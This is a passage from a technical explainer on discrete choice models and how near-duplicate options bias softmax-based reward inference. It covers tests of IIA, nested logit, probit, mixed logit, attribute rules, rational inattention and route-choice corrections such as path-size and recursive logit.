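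Crowding can reverse the conclusion. If the lawn is worth 3 instead of 2 to someone who likes the lake, the odds are 2.44 with equal cluster weights and 0.65 with Boltzmann weights. With Boltzmann weights, an analyst who sees someone walk beside the lake therefore becomes more confident that the person likes the road.

An analyst therefore has to consider what each candidate reward implies about the crowded options, as well as whether the demonstration lies in a crowded region. The same normaliser can cause problems in feedback on language models, where Pitis notes that a reward model can misrank answers when many of them are near-duplicates.

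### Changing the menu and tracking a ratio

The most direct test for crowding uses new choices. Pitis suggests fixing two actions and checking whether the log ratio of their probabilities changes when other actions are added or removed. Under IIA, this ratio should stay the same.

For the paths round the obstacle, the two fixed options can be the left path and the original right path. The experimenter randomly divides people into two groups, then shows one group these two paths and the other group all four. The log ratio for each group is the natural logarithm of the ratio of people who chose the left path to people who chose the original right path. If people treat the right-hand paths as separate options, the log ratio should be the same in both groups. If they treat them as one option and choose among them at random, it should be ln 3 higher in the four-path group, because the people who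 go right are split evenly among three paths.

Suppose each group has 200 people, and both split evenly between left and right. In the first group, 100 people choose each path, while in the second, 100 go left and about 33 choose each right-hand path. The log ratio of people going left to people choosing any one right-hand path rises from 0 to 1.1. The standard error of this increase is about 0.25, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 40 people in each group, the standard error would be about 0.55, and the same increase would be only just significant at the 5% level. Bobu and colleagues ran a menu test on paths like these and found that the share of people going left fell by much less than softmax predicted.

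The size of the change also helps in choosing the weights. If adding the two copies raises the log ratio by s, and the three right-hand paths are equally attractive, together they count as 3 exp(−s) options. For example, if the log ratio rises by 0.5, people treat the three paths as about 1.8 options.

A change in the ratio shows that IIA fails, but it points to crowding only if the option similar to the new one loses share relative to the other. Kruis and colleagues describe an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which people chose between $6 and a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. When the experimenters added a less attractive pen, only 2% of people chose it, but the share choosing the nice pen rose to 46%. The ratio of nice pen to money rose from 0.56 to 0.88, whereas a near-duplicate of the nice pen would have lowered it by taking some of that pen's choosers. A model that discounted the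 two pens for their similarity would make the prediction worse.

Adding an option can also make a middle option more popular. In another example from the same paper, people split evenly between a cheap camera and a medium one. When a more expensive camera was added, about half still chose the medium camera, and the rest were divided between the other two. The ratio of medium to cheap doubled, even though the new camera was not a copy of the cheap one. A test for crowding should therefore add options that are as good as the original and differ from it only in ways the person is unlikely to care about.

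The pony example suggests a broader version of the test. McFadden points out that every model based only on average values has a property called order independence: if one option is more likely than another on a menu, people must choose a third option less often against the first than against the second. Suppose people split evenly on every pair of pony, red bicycle and blue bicycle, but half of them choose the pony when all three are available. People choose the blue bicycle equally often against the pony and against the red bicycle, so order independence requires the pony and the red bicycle to be equally likely on the full menu. Because they are not, the result rules out softmax and every other model in this class.

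All of these tests need a menu of at least three options, so data in which people only ever compare two cannot reveal crowding.

A second choice by the same person can be another check. Kruis and colleagues consider a listener who has just chosen one of the Beethoven recordings and may now pick another record. They expect the listener would almost never take the other Beethoven recording. If people do behave this way, they probably treat the two recordings as substitutes, though a wish for variety could have the same effect.

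### The Hausman–McFadden test

Often the analyst has only a record of past choices and cannot change the menu. Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, showed how to test IIA with such data ("multinomial logit" is the economists' name for the softmax model). The analyst fits the model to all the options, then deletes some options along with everyone who chose them, and fits the model again to the remaining choices. If IIA holds, both fits estimate the same coefficients, apart from sampling error.

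The test statistic measures the gap between the two sets of estimates. Let d be the list of differences between the coefficients from the smaller menu and those from the full menu. Then

T = dᵀ (V_small − V_full)⁻¹ d

where V_small and V_full are the estimated covariance matrices of the two sets. The estimates from the full menu use more data and so vary less, and the difference between the matrices is the variance of d. In large samples, if softmax is correct, T follows a chi-square distribution, normally with as many degrees of freedom as there are coefficients in d. A value far above that number is evidence against the model.

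Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer. They suspected that the two kinds of dryer were close substitutes, so they refitted the model without the households that had no dryer. The coefficient on purchase cost stayed the same, but the one on running cost almost tripled. The test statistic T was 20.9 with six degrees of freedom, and it would exceed 16.8 by chance only 1% of the time.

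The change in coefficients also changed the preferences inferred from the model. The relative weights on purchase cost and running cost indicate how heavily households discount future spending. The implied discount rate was about 120% a year with the full menu, which Hausman and McFadden thought much too high, and about 40% with the smaller menu, still high but in line with other estimates for household appliances.

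They also warned that the test cannot distinguish a failure of IIA from a wrong choice of explanatory variables. Their data recorded which dryers households owned, not when they had bought them, and some residents may never have had a free choice. A positive result is therefore a reason to look for near-duplicates, but showing that they are the cause takes further evidence.

To use the test on trajectories, an analyst could delete the paths outside a suspected cluster and refit the reward weights to the choices within it. This works only if the features vary among the remaining paths. If the three right-hand paths have the same length and the same distance from the obstacle, the choices among them contain no information about the weight on either feature. The analyst then needs a larger, more varied cluster or demonstrations from rooms with different layouts. Choices from a single menu can't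 reveal the problem if each option's reward is fitted separately, since softmax can then match any set of choice shares exactly.

The usual way of calculating T is also faulty because it can give negative values, which are impossible for a chi-square variable. Vijverberg (2011), in *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test*, found 276 studies that had applied the test, and 16.2% of the values they reported were negative. Most of these studies took a negative value as support for IIA. The error comes from the covariance matrix for the smaller menu, because the usual formula treats the people who chose one of the remaining options as a fixed group. In another sample of choices, some of them would have chosen a deleted option, and some of the other people would have chosen a remaining one. The corrected formula includes everyone and weights each person by the predicted probability that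 they choose one of the remaining options.

This correction makes a large difference. Vijverberg simulated choices that violated IIA and looked at the samples in which the corrected test detected a violation at the 5% level. The usual test, even after an adjustment for its wrong distribution, was significant in only about 11% of these samples with 1,000 observations each, and in 21% of those with 7,500. But the corrected test has little power for some kinds of data, so passing it is weaker evidence for IIA than failing it is against it.

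### Adding copies and comparing posteriors

An analyst can measure how sensitive an inference is to crowding without collecting new choices. The analyst computes the posterior, adds exact copies of one option to the choice set, and computes the posterior again with the same demonstrations, prior and β. The copies give the person no new alternative, so any change in the posterior comes from how the analyst listed the options.

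In the example with two candidates, a left demonstration gives odds of 2.72 when the choice set contains one path on each side. Adding two copies of the right path raises the odds to 4.35 with Boltzmann weights and leaves them at 2.72 with equal cluster weights. The test has to add copies to only one option or cluster, because doubling every option multiplies both normalisers by two and leaves the posterior unchanged, however sensitive the model is to uneven crowding.

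The choice of which option to copy also matters because, by the rule above, copying an option doesn't change the odds between two candidates that give it the same probability. The analyst should therefore copy options to which the leading candidates give different probabilities. The analyst should also compare the whole posterior or the average reward weights, since the most probable candidate may stay the same while confidence in it changes a lot.

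The reverse procedure tests for crowding already in the choice set. The analyst groups paths whose features differ by less than some tolerance, keeps one from each group, and recomputes the posterior. If the posterior changes a lot, the conclusion depends on how many versions of each path the original list contained. The reduced list is clearly better when the grouped paths are exact duplicates. When they differ slightly, the result depends on the tolerance, and the analyst needs data on people's choices, such as those in the menu test, to find out which differences people ignore.

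## Choice models that group similar options

When people treat several options as one, the analyst needs a choice model that can do the same. Economists and psychologists have developed several such models since the early 1970s. Unlike softmax, each specifies which options go together, and each can restore some or all of the probability that the left path loses to the near-duplicates on the right.

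### Nested logit

Nested logit applies the softmax twice. The analyst sorts the options into groups called nests, and the person chooses a nest and then an option inside it:

P(c) = exp(V(c)) / Σ exp(V(c′))

P(o given c) = exp(βR(o)/λ) / Σ exp(βR(o′)/λ)

V(c) = λ log Σ exp(βR(o′)/λ)

The first sum runs over the nests, and the other two run over the options in nest c. V(c) is the value of having the whole nest to choose from, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ from nest to nest. Moshe Ben-Akiva developed the model for travel choices in 1973, and McFadden derived it from random utility in 1978 while studying where households choose to live.

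Put the left path in one nest and the three right-hand paths in another, all with reward R. The left nest is then worth βR and the right nest βR + λ log 3, so

P(left) = 1 / (1 + 3^λ)

This is 0.25 when λ is 1, as in softmax. It rises to 0.37 when λ is 0.5 and approaches 0.5 as λ approaches 0. In general, n equally good options in a nest count as n^λ options, so nested logit covers the range between Boltzmann weights and equal cluster weights. In the earlier example with two candidate rewards, a left demonstration gives odds of 3.49 when λ is 0.5, between the 4.35 of Boltzmann weights and the 2.72 of equal cluster weights.

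The menu test can be used to estimate λ. If adding the two copies raises the log ratio by s, then λ = 1 − s/ln 3, so a rise of 0.5 gives a λ of about 0.54. When the right-hand paths are equally good, a single menu cannot determine λ, because an even split between left and right could mean either equal rewards with λ near 0 or a better left path with λ at 1. The data therefore have to include clusters of different sizes.

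The formula also describes a person who chooses in a single step, maximising reward plus Gumbel noise that is correlated within each nest. In this notation, Bierlaire gives the correlation as 1 − λ², so a λ of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.75. *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* says this interpretation requires every λ to lie between 0 and 1. According to the textbook chapter *Nested Logit Model*, a nest should contain options that are similar in characteristics the analyst has left out of the model. For example, if the right-hand side of the room has a window that is not among the model's features, a passing wish for daylight makes all three right-hand paths more attractive.

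The parameter λ controls both how much the number of copies matters and how accurately people choose among them, and these two roles can conflict. Suppose one right-hand path is better than another by 0.5 and β is 1. Softmax makes the better path 1.65 times as likely as the other, while nested logit with λ at 0.25 makes it 7.4 times as likely, which is odd for paths that people can barely tell apart.

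### Options that belong to several groups

Nested logit forces the analyst to assign each path to one side of the obstacle, even if the path starts on the left and crosses to the right halfway along. Cross-nested logit lets each option belong to several nests in fractions that add up to one. Inside a nest, the analyst multiplies an option's exponentiated reward by its fraction and raises the product to the power 1/λ. The option's total probability is the sum of its probabilities across its nests. Wen and Koppelman, in *The Generalized Nested Logit Model*, also give each nest its own λ. On intercity travel data, their version fitted better than nested logit and two other models of this type.

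In the running example each path belongs to one side, so the answer is the same as for nested logit. The answers differ when there are three equally good paths: one on the left, one on the right and one that crosses, with half of the crossing path in each nest. With λ at 1, each path gets a third. With λ at 0.5, the outer paths get 0.4 each and the crossing path gets 0.2, because it competes with both of them. As λ approaches 0, the crossing path's probability falls to zero, because a full member is always chosen over a half-member when choice within the nest is nearly perfect. A very low λ is therefore hard to justify here.

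Both models belong to the generalised extreme value (GEV) family. *A Mixed Spatially Correlated Logit Model* notes that every member of this family has an explicit formula for its choice probabilities.

### Noise that similar options share

Probit starts from the noise itself. The person chooses the option with the highest sum of reward and normally distributed noise, as in Thurstone's theory, but the analyst specifies how strongly the noise in each pair of options is correlated. Suppose the left path has independent noise, every pair of right-hand paths has correlation ρ, and all the noise terms have the same variance. With equal rewards, the probability of going left is

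P(left) = 1/8 + (3/4π) arcsin((1 + ρ)/2)

This rises from 0.25 at ρ = 0 to 0.5 at ρ = 1. A correlation of 0.75 gives 0.38, close to nested logit's 0.37 for the same correlation. Even a correlation of 0.99 gives only 0.48.

In general, there is no such formula for larger menus or unequal rewards. The probability is then an integral over all the noise terms, which the analyst estimates by drawing the noise many times and counting how often each option has the highest sum of reward and noise. Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* describes simulation as the researcher's response to computers' inability to perform integration.

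Mixed logit reduces the amount of simulation. It splits the noise into a part z that similar options share and an independent Gumbel part, which gives a softmax for any fixed z:

P(o) = average over z of exp(βR(o) + z(o)) / Σ exp(βR(o′) + z(o′))

If the three right-hand paths in the running example share a normally distributed term with mean zero and standard deviation 2, the left path's probability is about 0.34. A larger standard deviation brings this closer to 0.5 but also makes the choice between left and right depend less on reward.

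The shared term often stands for differences in taste. Woerman, in *Generalized Extreme Value Models*, presents nested logit as a model of unobserved correlation between options and mixed logit as a model of varying preferences. If some people care more about length and others more about closeness to the obstacle, the utilities of paths with similar features rise and fall together from person to person, and the analyst doesn't need to define groups. These differences between people don't help when the aim is to infer one person's reward, because mixed logit with fixed weights is an ordinary softmax, which counts every copy of an option. To correct for crowding, the shared term has to vary between choices by the same person.

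Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) prove in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* that mixed logit, which averages softmax rules, can come arbitrarily close to any random utility model over a finite set of options, which a single softmax cannot do. In a random utility model, people maximise a utility that varies randomly.

### Elimination by aspects

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a different process in 1972. The person picks a desirable aspect, such as "passes the window", discards every option without it, and repeats the step until one option remains. More valuable aspects are more likely to be picked. If u(x) is the value of aspect x, and Aₓ is the set of options on menu A that have it, then

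P(o on menu A) = Σ u(x) P(o on menu Aₓ) / Σ u(x)

where the sums run over the aspects that at least one available option has. An aspect that every option has, such as reaching the goal, eliminates nothing and cancels out.

Give the left path an aspect of its own worth 1. Give the right-hand paths a common aspect worth 1 − v and let each also have a private aspect worth v. The left path then ties with any single right-hand path, because each is worth 1 in total. On the full menu, the aspects add up to 1 + (1 − v) + 3v, so

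P(left) = 1 / (2 + 2v)

This gives 0.25 when the right-hand paths have nothing in common, and approaches 0.5 as the value of their private aspects falls to zero. Unlike in nested logit, partial similarity has a direct interpretation here, as the share of a path's value that comes from aspects it has in common with the others.

The number of possible aspects is the main practical problem. In the general version, any group of options could share an aspect. Four options allow 14 groups smaller than the full menu, and twenty allow more than a million, so an analyst has to decide in advance which aspects matter.

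### The attribute rule

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer simplified this process to two steps. The person chooses one attribute from those represented on the menu, then chooses an option that has it. Each attribute x has a value w(x), and each option has an intensity η(x, o), a whole number that measures how strongly it has the attribute. The probability of choosing o is

P(o) = Σ [w(x) / Σ w(y)] × [η(x, o) / Σ η(x, o′)]

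The outer sum runs over o's attributes, the sum of w(y) over all attributes on the menu, and the last sum over all options on the menu. The first bracket is the probability of choosing the attribute, and the second is the probability of choosing o among the options that have it. If no two options share an attribute, the second bracket is always 1 and the formula is Luce's.

Suppose the four paths have only two attributes, "left" and "right", with equal values and intensities of 1. The person picks "left" half of the time and takes the left path. Otherwise they pick "right" and take one of the three right-hand paths, each of which has an overall probability of 1/6. Adding more copies on the right would split the same one-half probability among more paths.

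Gul and colleagues give an example with buses and a train, and the same numbers apply to these paths. If "right" is worth 3 and "left" is worth 2, a choice between the left path and any one right-hand path goes right with probability 0.6. When all the paths are available, the left path is chosen with probability 0.4 and each right-hand path with probability 0.2. The left path is the less likely choice in every pair but the most likely choice from the full set, which is impossible under softmax.

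Attributes can also overlap. In another of their examples, one airline flies to two destinations, and two others fly to one each. Travellers have no preference between the destinations or the airlines. Against one of the smaller airlines, the large airline gets everyone who picks the destination only it serves and half of those who pick the other, so its probability is 3/4. With all three airlines available, it gets half of the travellers to each destination, so its probability is 1/2. Softmax fitted to the pairwise choices would predict 3/5. Elimination by aspects, with the destinations as the only aspects, would predict that travellers always choose the large airline over a smaller one, since the destination both serve eliminates neither.

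An option's attributes have to be reasons for choosing it, and a list of its physical properties may not provide them. If the path that crosses from left to right had both "left" and "right" at full intensity, the rule would give it a probability of 1/2, as it does for the large airline. That suits the airline because serving two destinations is an advantage, but crossing the room is no advantage for a path. Giving each outer path an intensity of 2 for its own side, and the crossing path an intensity of 1 for both sides, brings all three to 1/3.

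Gul and colleagues also show what people's choices must look like for the rule to hold. They call two options duplicates if swapping one for the other never changes the probabilities of the remaining options. This definition depends only on behaviour, and it extends to sets of options, so the two smaller airlines together are a duplicate of the large one. The rule then rests on two conditions:

- Adding a duplicate of something already on the menu leaves the probabilities of options that have no overlap with it unchanged.
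- If people choose from set A against some rivals at least as often as they choose from set B against the same rivals, this remains true with different rivals, as long as none of the rivals overlaps with A or B.

Luce's model satisfies the second condition without the restriction on overlap. When the available options are varied enough, choices meet both conditions if and only if they follow a version of the attribute rule in which, for each attribute, at least two options have only that attribute. The choices then determine the set of attributes, their relative values, and the relative intensities within each attribute. An analyst can therefore, in principle, learn from choices alone which options are similar. But the proof requires many single-attribute options and duplicates of them. With fewer options, different sets of attributes can explain the same choices.

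The rule still cannot explain the experiment in which a second, less attractive pen made the first pen more popular, because under any random utility model a new option cannot make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Gul and colleagues suggest allowing attributes with negative value. An inferior option that shares a drawback with an existing one would then weaken the effect of that drawback and so help the existing option.

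Gul and colleagues also extend the rule to sequences of decisions, which matters when paths separate at different points. A turn has all the attributes of the paths it leads to, and the intensity of each attribute is the sum of its intensities across those paths. In the tree where one right-hand path separates first, the other two share a stretch with the left path. At the first fork, the shared stretch gets all of the choices based on "left" and two thirds of those based on "right", 5/6 in total. At the second fork the person goes left half of the time, so the left path's probability is 5/12. In the other two trees it is 1/2. They prove that, in a rich enough setting, only extensions of Luce's rule, where outcomes don't overlap, give the same probabilities in every tree without repeated outcomes. To correct for crowding without depending on the tree, an analyst has to apply the attribute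 rule to whole trajectories.

### When finding out costs attention

The models so far add noise to rewards that the person in some sense already knows. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, instead assume that the person does not know what the options are worth and has to pay to find out. The person has prior beliefs about the rewards, can ask any question about them, and pays in proportion to how much uncertainty the answers remove. This cost is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the person expects to need. Under the best strategy, the choice probabilities are

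P(o) = p(o) exp(R(o)/k) / Σ p(o′) exp(R(o′)/k)

where k is the cost of information and p(o) is the overall probability of choosing o, averaged over everything the person believes possible. This is the softmax with option weights, and 1/k takes the place of β. When information is expensive, choices depend more on p and less on the actual rewards.

The weights p come from the same optimisation. They maximise the average, over the person's prior beliefs, of

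k log Σ p(o) exp(R(o)/k)

This formula shows why the model treats duplicates as one option. If the person knows that the three right-hand paths have the same reward, even without knowing what it is, their terms combine into the sum of their weights times a single exponential. Only that sum matters, so the problem is the same as with one right-hand path. The person gains nothing by investigating which copy is best, and not doing so adds no separate errors. If left and right look equally promising in advance and turn out to be equally good, the left path's probability is 1/2. The model doesn't determine how the other 1/2 is split among the right-hand paths.

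If the person instead doesn't know that the right-hand paths are alike, and all four look the same in advance, the weights are equal and the left path's probability is 1/4. The model can therefore give either probability for the same four paths, depending on what the person believed before looking.

Matějka and McKay also cover options that are similar without being duplicates. If the rewards of two options become more likely to be high or low together, while each option looks as good as before, the probability of choosing either of them falls. In their example, a traveller chooses between two buses that may be fast or slow and a train whose value is known to be halfway between that of a fast bus and a slow one. The traveller takes a bus half of the time if the buses always have the same speed, and every time if one is fast exactly when the other is slow.

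Unlike random utility models, this model allows a new option to make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Suppose a person takes a safe option without checking a risky one that is probably worse. If a third option with a large possible gain or loss becomes available, it may be worth investigating the circumstances that determine what each option is worth, and the person may then discover that the risky option is better than the safe one.

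Choices alone cannot establish that attention is the cause. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, with other measures of information cost and for a given prior, a rationally inattentive person's choice probabilities can match those of any model that adds random noise to utility. An analyst who finds that nested logit fits the data can therefore attribute the pattern to either shared noise or rational inattention.

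### Choosing among the models

| Model | Source of the similarity | What to estimate besides rewards | Computing probabilities | Continuous options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested logit | Analyst's nests | One λ per nest | Explicit formula | Needs sharp boundaries between nests |
| Cross-nested logit | Analyst's nests and fractions | λ values and fractions | Explicit formula | Fractions can change gradually |
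| Probit | Analyst's correlations | Up to about n²/2 numbers for n options | Simulation | Correlation can depend on distance |
| Mixed logit | Shared terms or varying tastes | Spread of each shared term | Softmax averaged over draws | Needs a normaliser for every draw |
| Elimination by aspects | Person's aspects | A value for each aspect | Repeated calculation on smaller menus | Needs discrete aspects |
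| Attribute rule | Person's attributes | Attribute values and intensities | Explicit formula | Needs exactly matching attributes |
| Rational inattention | Person's prior beliefs | Prior beliefs and k | Optimisation to find the weights | Usually a difficult numerical problem |

The time it takes to compute probabilities matters more in reward inference than in most economic applications, because the analyst needs the normaliser for every candidate reward. With 1,000 candidates and 500 draws of the shared noise, mixed logit requires 500,000 normalisers, while nested logit requires 1,000. Rational inattention requires only one optimisation across all the candidates for a given menu and k, because its weights depend on the person's prior beliefs and not on the actual rewards.

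Gul and colleagues prove that attribute rules can approximate any random utility model on a finite set of options, including nested logit, probit and elimination by aspects. Flexibility is therefore a weak reason to prefer one model over another. In practice, the models differ in how much the analyst has to specify. Nested logit is the natural starting point when the options fall into a few clearly separate clusters, since the analyst specifies only the clusters and one number for each cluster with more than one member.

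Similar options are harder to group when they are continuous trajectories. Nested logit treats two paths a centimetre apart as unrelated if they fall in different groups. With the attribute rule, if a path's attribute is its exact list of features, almost no two paths share an attribute, and the rule reduces to softmax. Bobu and colleagues therefore replaced exact matches with a gradual measure of similarity. Transport researchers use a simpler compromise, which keeps the softmax but reduces the value of routes that overlap.

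### Whether to change the formula or the list of options

A defender of softmax can object that these models are unnecessary. If the analyst lists "left" and "right" as the options, softmax gives each a probability of 1/2, so on this view the mistake was to list three copies of the same option. In *GEV*, a chapter of the same book, Train (2012) makes a related defence, that IIA can be seen as the natural result of a well-specified model, in which the reward function captures everything that similar options have in common and only unrelated noise remains. Pitis also attributes the distortion to the combination of IIA and the decision to treat superficially different options as independent.

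The objection's arithmetic is correct. When the three right-hand paths are equally good, deleting two of them has the same effect on the choice between left and right as giving each of the three a weight of 1/3. Adding missing features to the reward is less reliable, because it removes only the shared noise that those features caused. If two copies still share any noise, softmax will still overcount them. Train concedes that researchers often cannot capture every source of correlation, and IIA then fails.

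To correct the list, someone must also decide which options are the same. Gul and colleagues accept that Luce's model would work if the analyst could describe the options by what drives the choice, but point out that this is rarely clear-cut. The grouping also depends on the person, since someone who cares mainly about colour may group a red bus with a red train, however similar the two buses look.

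Sometimes no list of merged options matches how people choose. Merging can make the three right-hand paths count as one, two or three options, but a menu test may show that people treat them as 1.8. Merging is also a problem when paths vary continuously. Suppose a person ignores differences of 5 centimetres, and 41 parallel paths lie 5 centimetres apart. Merging every pair of neighbours turns the whole row into one option, although the person can easily distinguish the paths at its ends, which are two metres apart. Splitting the row anywhere separates two neighbouring paths that the person regards as the same.

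Grouping models also require the analyst to judge which options are similar, but part of that judgement can be tested. If the analyst fits nested logit to menus of different sizes, a λ near 1 means the nests were unnecessary, and a λ near 0 means the options within a nest could have been merged. A few demonstrations of one task in one room rarely include enough variation in the menu, so the analyst usually has to measure similarity another way, such as by the distance between paths or the difference in their features.

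## Corrections for overlapping routes

On a road network, the similarity of two routes can be measured by the length of road they share. Suppose two drivers cross a city on the same motorway and leave it one exit apart. They meet the same traffic for most of the trip, and anything about the motorway that the analyst has not measured affects both routes equally. The drivers may not think of them as different routes. A softmax that gives each route independent noise therefore overcounts them, as it overcounts the three right-hand paths round the obstacle.

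Transport researchers have corrected for overlap between routes since the 1990s. The simplest corrections keep the softmax and lower each route's value according to how much it overlaps with the others.

### C-logit and path size

Ennio Cascetta and colleagues proposed C-logit in 1996. It subtracts a "commonality factor" CF from each route's exponent:

P(i) = exp(βR(i) − CF(i)) / Σ exp(βR(j) − CF(j))

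CF(i) = c log Σ (Lᵢⱼ / √(Lᵢ Lⱼ))^γ

Lᵢ is the length of route i, and Lᵢⱼ is the length of road that routes i and j share. The sum in the second line runs over every route in the choice set, including i itself, so a route that shares no road with the others has a factor of zero. The positive numbers c and γ control the strength of the correction.

Moshe Ben-Akiva and Michel Bierlaire followed in 1999 with path-size logit, which *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) calls arguably the most commonly used route choice model. It gives each route a size between 0 and 1:

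S(i) = Σ (ℓₐ / Lᵢ) × (1 / Nₐ)

The sum runs over the links in the route, where a link is a stretch of road between two junctions, ℓₐ is the length of link a, and Nₐ is the number of routes in the choice set that use it. The choice probability is

P(i) = S(i)^b exp(βR(i)) / Σ S(j)^b exp(βR(j))

so S(i)^b is an option weight. Setting b to 0 gives the Boltzmann model.

Suppose the three right-hand paths share 90% of their length and have the last 10% to themselves. Each has a size of 0.9/3 + 0.1 = 0.4, while the left path has a size of 1. With equal rewards and b at 1, the probability of going left is

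1 / (1 + 3 × 0.4) = 1/2.2

or about 0.45. C-logit with c and γ at 1 divides the weight of each right-hand path by 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8, which gives the left path 0.48. Both models approach 1/2 as the shared part grows to the whole length. The correction carries over to inference. In the earlier example with two candidate rewards, a left demonstration gives odds of 2.96 with path size, compared with 4.35 for Boltzmann weights and 2.72 for equal cluster weights.

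The formulas differ because C-logit adds up overlaps pair by pair, while path size counts the routes on each link. Suppose a route shares half of its length with each of two others of the same length. If they overlap different halves of it, both formulas give the route a weight of 1/2. If they overlap the same half, the route has the other half to itself, and path size gives it a weight of 2/3, while C-logit still gives it 1/2.

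The right value of b depends on how people perceive overlap. At b = 2, the three right-hand paths together count for less than half of one path, and the left path has a probability of 0.68. Overlap can even be an advantage, since a passenger at a stop served by several lines can take whichever comes first. *Perception of overlap in multi-modal urban transit route choice* (Dixit, Cats and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier research on urban transit as inconclusive about how travellers perceive overlap. Estimating b from choices is safer than assuming it is 1.

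Path sizes also have to change with the menu. If two of the right-hand paths close, the remaining one no longer overlaps with anything, and the left path should get probability 1/2. An analyst who keeps the old sizes will predict 1/1.4, or about 0.71. Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015) point out in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis* that a softmax with path size keeps the IIA property unless the analyst updates the sizes.

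Another weakness is that Nₐ counts every listed route equally, however absurd. Adding a detour that follows the left path for 90% of that path's length, then wanders so far that nobody would take it, reduces the left path's size from 1 to 0.55 and its probability from 0.45 to 0.31. *Path Size Logit route choice models* presents an adaptive version that calculates the sizes from the routes' choice probabilities, so an unlikely detour hardly affects them. Because the sizes and probabilities then depend on each other, the analyst has to find values at which they agree. The paper proves that such values always exist and gives conditions under which they are unique.

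### Recursive logit

Both corrections need a list of routes, and a real network has far too many to list. A short list can badly distort the inferred reward. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019) simulates travellers on a small network with 15 routes, where each unit of travel time reduces the reward by 2 points. It then fits softmax models with shorter lists, adding the observed route whenever it is missing. With 5 or 8 routes on the list, the fitting procedure failed to converge and ended with a positive weight on travel time, which would mean that travellers prefer longer trips. With 12 routes, the estimated weight was −2.06, close to the true value of −2.

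Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013), in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, avoid the list altogether. In their recursive logit model, the driver chooses the next link at each junction, following the soft Bellman recursion. If k is the current link, r(a|k) is the reward for taking link a next, and z(k) stands for exp(βV(k)), the recursion becomes

z(k) = Σ exp(β r(a|k)) z(a)

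which is a set of linear equations, one for each link, that a computer can solve directly. The result is a softmax over every possible route, including the infinitely many that go round in circles.

On a network with four routes of lengths 2, 3, 4 and 6, Zimmermann and Frejinger calculate a probability of 0.657 for the shortest. When they add a link that creates a loop, this falls to 0.637, because the model then also includes routes that go round the loop one or more times. Routes that go round it at least twice have a total probability of only 0.0009.

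Zimmermann and Frejinger describe the maximum-entropy IRL model of Ziebart and colleagues as equivalent to recursive logit, except in how the values are computed. Ziebart and colleagues approximate them, while recursive logit solves a system of linear equations. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) lists the conditions for equivalence: outcomes are deterministic, rewards are additive and undiscounted, the Gumbel noise is independent with equal spread, the traveller is certain to reach the destination, and the normaliser is finite.

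Loops can violate the last condition. Suppose β is 1 and a loop leads back to the same junction at a cost of 0.5. Going round it n times multiplies a route's weight by exp(−0.5n), so the weights add up to a finite total. If the junction has two such loops, the driver can make n circuits in 2ⁿ ways, with a combined weight of 2ⁿ exp(−0.5n). This grows with n, so the normaliser is infinite and the model gives no probabilities. Mai and colleagues note that a solution exists only if the costs are large enough relative to the number of paths.

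Recursive logit is a softmax over routes, so it also has IIA over routes, as *A perturbed utility route choice model* (2021) observes. It gives the left path a probability of 1/4 no matter how much road the right-hand paths share.

### Changing the reward or changing the recursion

Path size does not fit directly into recursive logit, because it needs a list of routes and because the recursion needs a reward that adds up link by link. Fosgerau and colleagues therefore introduced a substitute called link size. As *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025) explains, the analyst first runs an ordinary recursive logit with preset reward weights and calculates the expected flow on each link for one origin and destination. The flow F(a) then becomes another feature in the reward:

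V(k) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β(r(a|k) + d F(a) + V(a)))

A negative d makes busy links less attractive. The equations remain linear, but the analyst has to calculate the flows separately for each origin-destination pair.

Suppose each of the four paths has two links and the right-hand paths share their first link. In the first run, the flow is 3/4 on the shared link and 1/4 on every other link. The flows add up to 1/2 along the left path and to 1 along each right-hand path. With β = 1 and d = −1, the left path's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.35. A d of about −2.2 would raise it to 1/2. The penalty also depends on how the map divides roads into links. If the left path were drawn as four links, its flows would also add up to 1 and its probability would stay at 0.25. Like path size, link size leaves IIA intact if the analyst does not recalculate it after the network changes.

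Nested recursive logit, the model that Mai and colleagues proposed, changes the recursion itself. It lets the noise differ from link to link, which amounts to giving each link its own rationality parameter β(k):

V(k) = (1/β(k)) log Σ exp(β(k)(r(a|k) + V(a)))

The crowding bonus for n equally good continuations is now (log n)/β(k), so a high β(k) on a shared stretch of road reduces the bonus for the routes that branch off it. If β is 1 at the first turn and 2 on the stretch that the right-hand paths share, turning right is worth R + (log 3)/2, and the left path's probability is 0.37. Nested logit gives the same result when λ = 0.5. Mai and colleagues found that the two models also agreed on a larger network whose routes fall into separate groups.

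When the analyst multiplies the link probabilities along a route, the V terms no longer cancel. The ratio between two routes' probabilities then depends on values across the whole network, so IIA fails. In one example, six routes form two groups of three. Closing the most popular route raises the probabilities of the other two routes in its group by 151% and of the three in the other group by 93%. Under ordinary recursive logit, all five probabilities would rise by about 81%.

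This flexibility takes much more computation because the equations are no longer linear, so the analyst has to solve them by repeated approximation for every set of weights. Zimmermann and Frejinger report that, for a model of bicycle routes on a network with 42,384 links, ordinary recursive logit took one hour to estimate and nested recursive logit took 336 hours.

The nests also depend on where routes separate. In the tree where two right-hand paths share their first stretch with the left path, setting β(k) to 2 on that stretch lowers the left path's probability to 0.21, which is further from 1/2 than the softmax result. This could be correct on a road network, because the left route shares road with the other two. If a person thinks only of passing the obstacle on the left or the right, the lower probability makes the error worse.

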